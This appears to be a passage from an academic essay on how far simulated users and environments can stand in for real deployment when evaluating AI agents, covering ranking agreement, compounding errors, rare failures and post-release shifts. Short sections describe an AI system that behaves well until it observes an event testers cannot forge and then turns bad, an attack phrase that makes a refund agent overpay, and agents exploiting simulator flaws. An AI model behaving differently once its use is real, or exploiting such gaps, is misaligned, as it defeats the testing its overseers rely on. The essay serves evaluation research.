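The argument fails if simulated customers help some agents more than others. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and agent B guesses them. With simulated customers, who explain everything at the start, A succeeds in 80 per cent of conversations and B in 84 per cent. Real customers leave things out, and with them A succeeds in 72 per cent and B in 60 per cent. The simulation would then rank the agents wrongly because its customers never leave out details, a problem A handles better than B.

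Seshadri et al. and Zhou et al. each had people talk to only one agent, so their studies can't show whether this happens. Kantharuban and Mueller say they have not tested rankings either.

The best evidence that language models can stand in for human users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between people and nine assistants on mathematics tutoring and writing. Giving the simulator a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and style raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulation cost less than 3 per cent as much as using people.

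These correlations are across 27 pairings of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, not across nine assistants, so some of the agreement may reflect hard problems getting lower ratings from everyone. The researchers also drew each profile from the same human conversation that the simulator had to match. A developer with a new assistant could reuse the profiles, but would have no human conversations with that assistant to draw on.

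Other studies suggest that simulated users can separate good systems from bad ones but are less reliable at ranking systems of similar quality. *EIBench* (2026) used two different simulators to rank models on how they handle people's emotions. As with the two smart-home simulators, agreement between simulators did not guarantee agreement with reality. The two rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with people's preferences, and the two models that people ranked highest were only near the middle of both simulated rankings.

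*AutoSim* (2026) used a simulator to rank twelve conversational search systems and compared the result with a ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 83 per cent of pairs of systems. Among the six systems closest in quality, the simulator ordered ten of 15 pairs correctly on data from 2023 and 14 of 15 on data from 2024. With so few systems, the difference between the two years could easily be chance.

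Looking human is not a reliable sign that a simulator ranks search systems accurately. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared several measures of realism with this accuracy. Simulators ranked systems more accurately if they matched how far down the results real users clicked. With the two main datasets combined, a classifier's judgement of whether a session looked human was almost uncorrelated with ranking accuracy (0.09).

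To establish the defence, researchers would need several agents of similar quality that differ in how they handle missing information and complaints. They would publish the simulated ranking, then randomly assign real customers with their own orders to the agents. They would need about 1,400 conversations with each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 65 and 70 per cent. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their 909 conversations, or $11 each. At that rate, testing with paid participants would cost about $15,000 per agent. The researchers should also compare the rankings within each language and dialect, since the best agent overall may not be the best for every group.

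A shop that releases its agents in stages already assigns customers to them and counts the failures. If it also recorded the agents' simulated ranking before each release, it could gather this evidence with little extra work.

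## Is perfect fidelity impossible?

Better engineering has narrowed many of the differences between simulated and real settings, but six arguments suggest that nobody can remove them all. An argument of principle would hold even for an evaluator with unlimited money and data, while an argument of practice shows only that perfect fidelity would take too much money or data.

### Open systems

Every model leaves something out. The shop's copied database doesn't show that the courier's van has just broken down, though the delay could lead to a real refund. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued this as a matter of principle in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were writing about simulations of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments use to judge whether a site is safe for nuclear waste.

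"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" distinguishes closed systems, such as a mathematical proof, from open ones, in which something outside the description can always affect the outcome. For example, someone says they will stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but a death in the family calls them away. Their statement was honest but incomplete. Groundwater models are also incomplete, because engineers measure the rock in a few places and infer the rest.

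A correct prediction can't prove that such a model is true. A perfect simulator would predict the shop's overpayment rate correctly, but so might one with two errors that cancel out. Treating the correct prediction as proof is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Correct predictions make it more probable that a model is sound, especially if they are numerous and varied. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and say it is always a matter of degree. Taylor and colleagues add that any referent is a finite set of information, while an unlimited number of phenomena could influence the real system.

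This argument is about what anyone can prove, so it leaves open whether a faithful simulation can exist. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model of a particular site might be accurate, although nobody could demonstrate it. They also make an exception for closed systems, which matters more for software than for groundwater. If the shop calculates refunds with a program that uses no clock, network or random numbers, engineers can run the same program in the test and get the same answers, though customers and the payment company remain open systems.

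Engineers who simulate physical processes make a similar distinction. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify with high confidence that a program solves its equations correctly, but that validating the equations against reality is the major bottleneck.

Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models consider validation essential and others consider it impossible. Part of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues object to validation when it means demonstrating that a model reflects the real world. The US Department of Defense asks only how accurately a simulation represents the world for a stated use, which testers can answer as a matter of degree.

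### Compounding errors

Even if engineers get every simulated response almost right, an agent on a long task receives hundreds of them, and each becomes part of the history that shapes the next. Suppose that each response differs from the real one by at most e in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any event. Whole runs of H steps then differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

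We can show this by comparing the test and real use side by side. Two distributions that differ by e overlap by 1 − e, so their responses can be paired to match with probability 1 − e. While the two histories agree, the agent acts the same way in both, and the next responses can match with the same probability. The runs therefore stay identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the corresponding result for the state reached after a given number of steps.

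| Steps | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |

Engineers would need an e of about 0.001 per cent to keep runs of 1,000 steps within one percentage point of real use, whatever the agent does. No practical discriminator test could confirm a difference that small.

The *simulation lemma* of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, is more reassuring. It concerns a policy's expected return, which is the reward an agent can expect from following a given rule for choosing actions. Suppose that every transition probability and average reward in a model is within α of its true value. The expected return over T steps is then within ε of the true one if α is no larger than roughly

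(ε / (N × T × G))²

Here N is the number of possible states and G is the largest possible return. If T doubles and the other quantities stay the same, α must be four times smaller. This is demanding, but far less so than if the required accuracy grew exponentially with the length of the task. However, a conversation has practically unlimited possible states, so the formula gives no usable figure for the refund test.

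Later versions of the lemma avoid N by measuring the error in each step's whole distribution. Lobel and Parr show that the usual version still overstates the possible error, because it keeps adding each step's misplaced probability even after the total passes 100 per cent. Suppose an agent can earn one point per step, the simulator scores each step correctly, and e is 0.1 per cent. Over 3,000 steps, the older formula gives a maximum error of about 4,500 points, although the agent can earn only 3,000. Lobel and Parr's formula gives about 2,050.

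No smaller bound can cover every case, because some environments reach this one exactly. For example, if a simulated payment service has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of locking the agent out permanently, and the real service never does, the simulated agent has a 63 per cent chance of being locked out after 1,000 steps. Most errors do less damage. A simulated customer who writes "thanks" where a real one would write "thank you" changes the record but probably not the refund, and an agent that checks an order twice can recover from misreading it once.

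Experiments have found both harmless and disastrous errors. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models, programs that learn to predict how an environment will change. One model's error grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead, while the other three models' errors changed much less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to simulate four text environments. Agents attempted tasks in the simulation, and the researchers then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The last column is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' usual success rate in the real environment.

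| Environment | Exact predictions of the next state | Replay success relative to usual success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 79.1% | 67% |

Most of the inexact predictions in TextWorld were evidently harmless, partly because different wordings can describe the same situation. If every one had been a serious error, only about 3 per cent of ten-step runs would have avoided one. Predictions were exact more often in WebShop than in TextWorld, but WebShop's replay score was much lower, mainly because the model could not predict the wide variety of search results. A few real observations can stop a simulation from drifting. When the researchers started the WebShop simulation with real search results, the replay score for one agent, GPT-4o, rose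 from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, report a far worse case. They had a language model simulate ALFWorld from a written description, without training it for the purpose. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of tasks in the simulation, but only 3 per cent of its action sequences worked in the real game. In one run, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The simulator treated the command as successful, and all its later output was consistent with that mistake.

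The researchers also built a simulator that tracked the current state and consulted notes drawn from 40 recorded games. This simulator correctly replied that nothing had happened, and the agent went on to find the right command. The agent succeeded in 88 per cent of tasks in this simulator, and 85 per cent of its action sequences worked in the real game. The example suggests that the first simulator failed more because one wrong rule could spoil every task that depended on it than because many small errors accumulated. Long and colleagues note that the better simulator is still limited by what can be learned from the recorded games.

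*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several methods reduce compounding errors but none eliminates them. Compounding explains why small errors matter in long tasks, but it rules out perfect fidelity only if other arguments show that some error is unavoidable. If e is zero, as it is for an exact copy of a closed program, the formula gives zero for a task of any length.

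### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot fails catastrophically in one of every 10 million conversations. The probability that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. If the simulation contains none, the evaluator can conclude only that the true rate is probably below some limit. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the limit for n conversations is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. For 1 million conversations, this is 3 per million, or 30 times the actual rate. A service with 100 million conversations a day would expect ten failures a day at the actual rate, but the evaluator could not rule out 300.

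This argument shows only a practical limit, since a simulation of 30 million conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of containing the failure. It also applies to real conversations, because a million of them would be just as likely to miss the failure as a million simulated ones. Rare failures still make fidelity harder to check, because a simulator that reproduces one and a simulator that leaves it out will look the same in almost any comparison an evaluator has the resources to run.

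Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, in which evaluators simulate risky conversations more often than they occur in deployment, then correct for the difference. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are about medicines, and failures occur only in those, at a rate of one in 100,000. A million simulated conversations about medicines would contain about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 100 then gives the rate across all conversations.

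The method works only if the evaluator knows roughly which subjects produce failures. If half the failures occurred in conversations about other subjects, the estimate would be half the true rate. Williams and colleagues also warn that a model with new abilities could fail in ways that no old conversation would trigger, however large or well chosen the sample.

### Changes in use after release

A simulator has to represent next month's users to forecast next month's failures. Williams and colleagues note that use changes for several reasons, including new applications, world events, new outside tools and the time of year. They therefore treat their forecasts as conditional on the kinds of conversation they sampled.

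Releasing a system can change how people use it. Users bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, and attackers can study it and share what they learn. Suppose a certain phrase makes the refund agent overpay half the time. Before release, one customer in 10,000 uses it, so it causes overpayments in 0.005 per cent of conversations. If customers share the phrase online and 2 per cent of them start using it, the rate rises 200-fold, to 1 per cent. A simulator that perfectly reproduced the conversations from before the release would have predicted the lower rate.

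Models of natural systems such as groundwater can also fail over time, even though these systems don't react to being modeled. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared earlier models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modelers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated a change in it.

The argument rests partly on principle, because no data exist on how people will respond to a system they have never used. Evaluators can still prepare for some changes. If hired attackers found the phrase before release, the shop could measure how often it worked and calculate the cost for any share of customers who used it. The shop could also calculate a failure rate for each kind of request and recombine the rates when the mix changed. Neither precaution would help with a phrase or a kind of request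 that nobody had thought of.

### Events that a tester cannot forge

A tester can copy records of past events, but there are some real events that no one can produce or imitate in advance. In principle, a system could behave well until it observed such an event and badly afterwards. Every earlier test would show only the good behaviour, however realistic the test was.

This argument shows only that such a system is possible in principle, not how likely one is. It applies only to systems that behave differently once they are sure their use is real. A system also could not recognise a test by the event's absence, because real use before the event would lack it too. A system that waited for the event would therefore have to behave well until then in real use as well as in tests.

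### Confirmation by real measurements

The fourth view's point that checking a simulator already takes real data is strongest as an argument against perfect fidelity. To confirm that a simulator was perfect, the shop would have to compare it with real use in every situation, including the rarest, and there would be nothing left for the simulator to predict. Oreskes and colleagues make the same point about natural systems, which we would not need to model if we had complete access to them.

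Measuring a system can also change it. Closely spaced drill holes may alter how water flows through rock, and Oreskes and colleagues remark that knowing the rock's properties perfectly would mean having "to mine out the region being modeled". Similarly, customers might behave differently if the shop asked them what they were thinking after every message.

This objection holds in principle against confirming perfect fidelity by comparing results, but it is much weaker against an approximate check, because one set of real measurements can support many simulated tests. About 1,000 real conversations are enough to measure a success rate to within three percentage points. If the shop used them to check its simulator and then tested 20 new agents on 1,000 simulated conversations each, it would spare real customers 20,000 conversations with untested agents. It would still have to assume that the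 simulator was as accurate for the new agents as for the old one.

### Weaker requirements

Many evaluators would say they don't need perfect fidelity. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe four requirements for a simulator, from strongest to weakest. A policy's *value* is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

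| Requirement | What has to match | In the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Probability of every sequence of events, under every policy | Whole conversations, down to the wording |
| Single steps | Probability of each next state, in the situations that relevant policies reach | Each customer reply and payment result |
| Policy values | Value of every policy in a chosen group | Success rate of every agent the shop might test |
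| Optimal value | Value of the best policy | Success rate of the best possible agent |

A simulator that meets a stronger requirement generally meets the weaker ones too, but the reverse is usually false. Dann and colleagues call it "typically infeasible and unnecessary" to match trajectories everywhere. Their example is a room where a television shows static. A simulator without the static would fail the trajectory requirement because it leaves out a large amount of random detail. But if the static affects neither the agent's task nor its reward, the simulator can still give every policy exactly the right value.

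Requiring a simulator to match only the optimal value is too weak a standard. Suppose a shop has three refund agents with real success rates of 80, 70 and 40 per cent, and a simulator estimates these rates as 80, 10 and 79 per cent. The simulator is right about the best agent but would lead the shop to choose the worst one as a backup.

Dann and colleagues aim to match policy values, and they propose building a simulator through a contest:

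minimise over simulators M̂: the maximum over policies π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

Here V(π, M) is the value of policy π in the real environment M, and V(π, M̂) is its value in the simulator. One program searches for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and another adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. The search matters because a simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that an agent learns to exploit, as the navigation robots did by sliding along simulated walls.

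In experiments on simple control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible performance in the target environment. These tasks were much simpler than a conversation with a customer, so the results don't show that anyone can yet meet the requirement for a refund agent.

Policy-value matching is close to the second view's standard of predicting real results, but it has to hold for every policy in the group, including those nobody has tried in real use. It also covers only one reward, so a simulator that matched success rates would need a new check before the shop used it to predict overpayments.

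### Which arguments survive the reply

If the shop needs only accurate success rates, its simulator can leave out the courier's van unless breakdowns affect those rates. The shop still can't prove that it has left out nothing important, but every empirical claim has that uncertainty. The confirmation argument is also much weaker, because the shop can check a success rate to within three points with about 1,000 real conversations instead of a complete record of real use.

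Only errors that change the score matter, so researchers can test for compounding by replaying simulated actions in the real environment and checking how often the score changes. In structured text games, the trained simulators came close to meeting the weaker requirement. The WebShop results suggest that compounding is still a serious problem in open-ended settings where the simulator has to invent much of what the agent sees.

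The argument from rare failures still holds because values are averages. A failure in one of 10 million conversations lowers the success rate by 0.00001 percentage points, so a simulator that never produces it can still match the real rate almost perfectly. An evaluator could give the failure an enormous penalty so that it affects the average, but the estimated value would then depend on whether the sample happened to contain one or two such cases, which is the original problem again.

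Changes in use also remain a problem, because an agent's value depends on the situations it meets. A simulator that matches last month's customers may give the wrong success rates for customers who arrive after release, including those who have learned a phrase that makes the agent overpay.

For most systems, leaving out an event that testers cannot fake doesn't change the test results. But if a system waits for such an event before changing its behaviour, a simulator without the event gives wrong results for everything the system would do afterwards, however realistic the rest of the simulation is. Evaluators would have to find this tendency by examining the system's internal workings, or detect the change in behaviour by monitoring real use.
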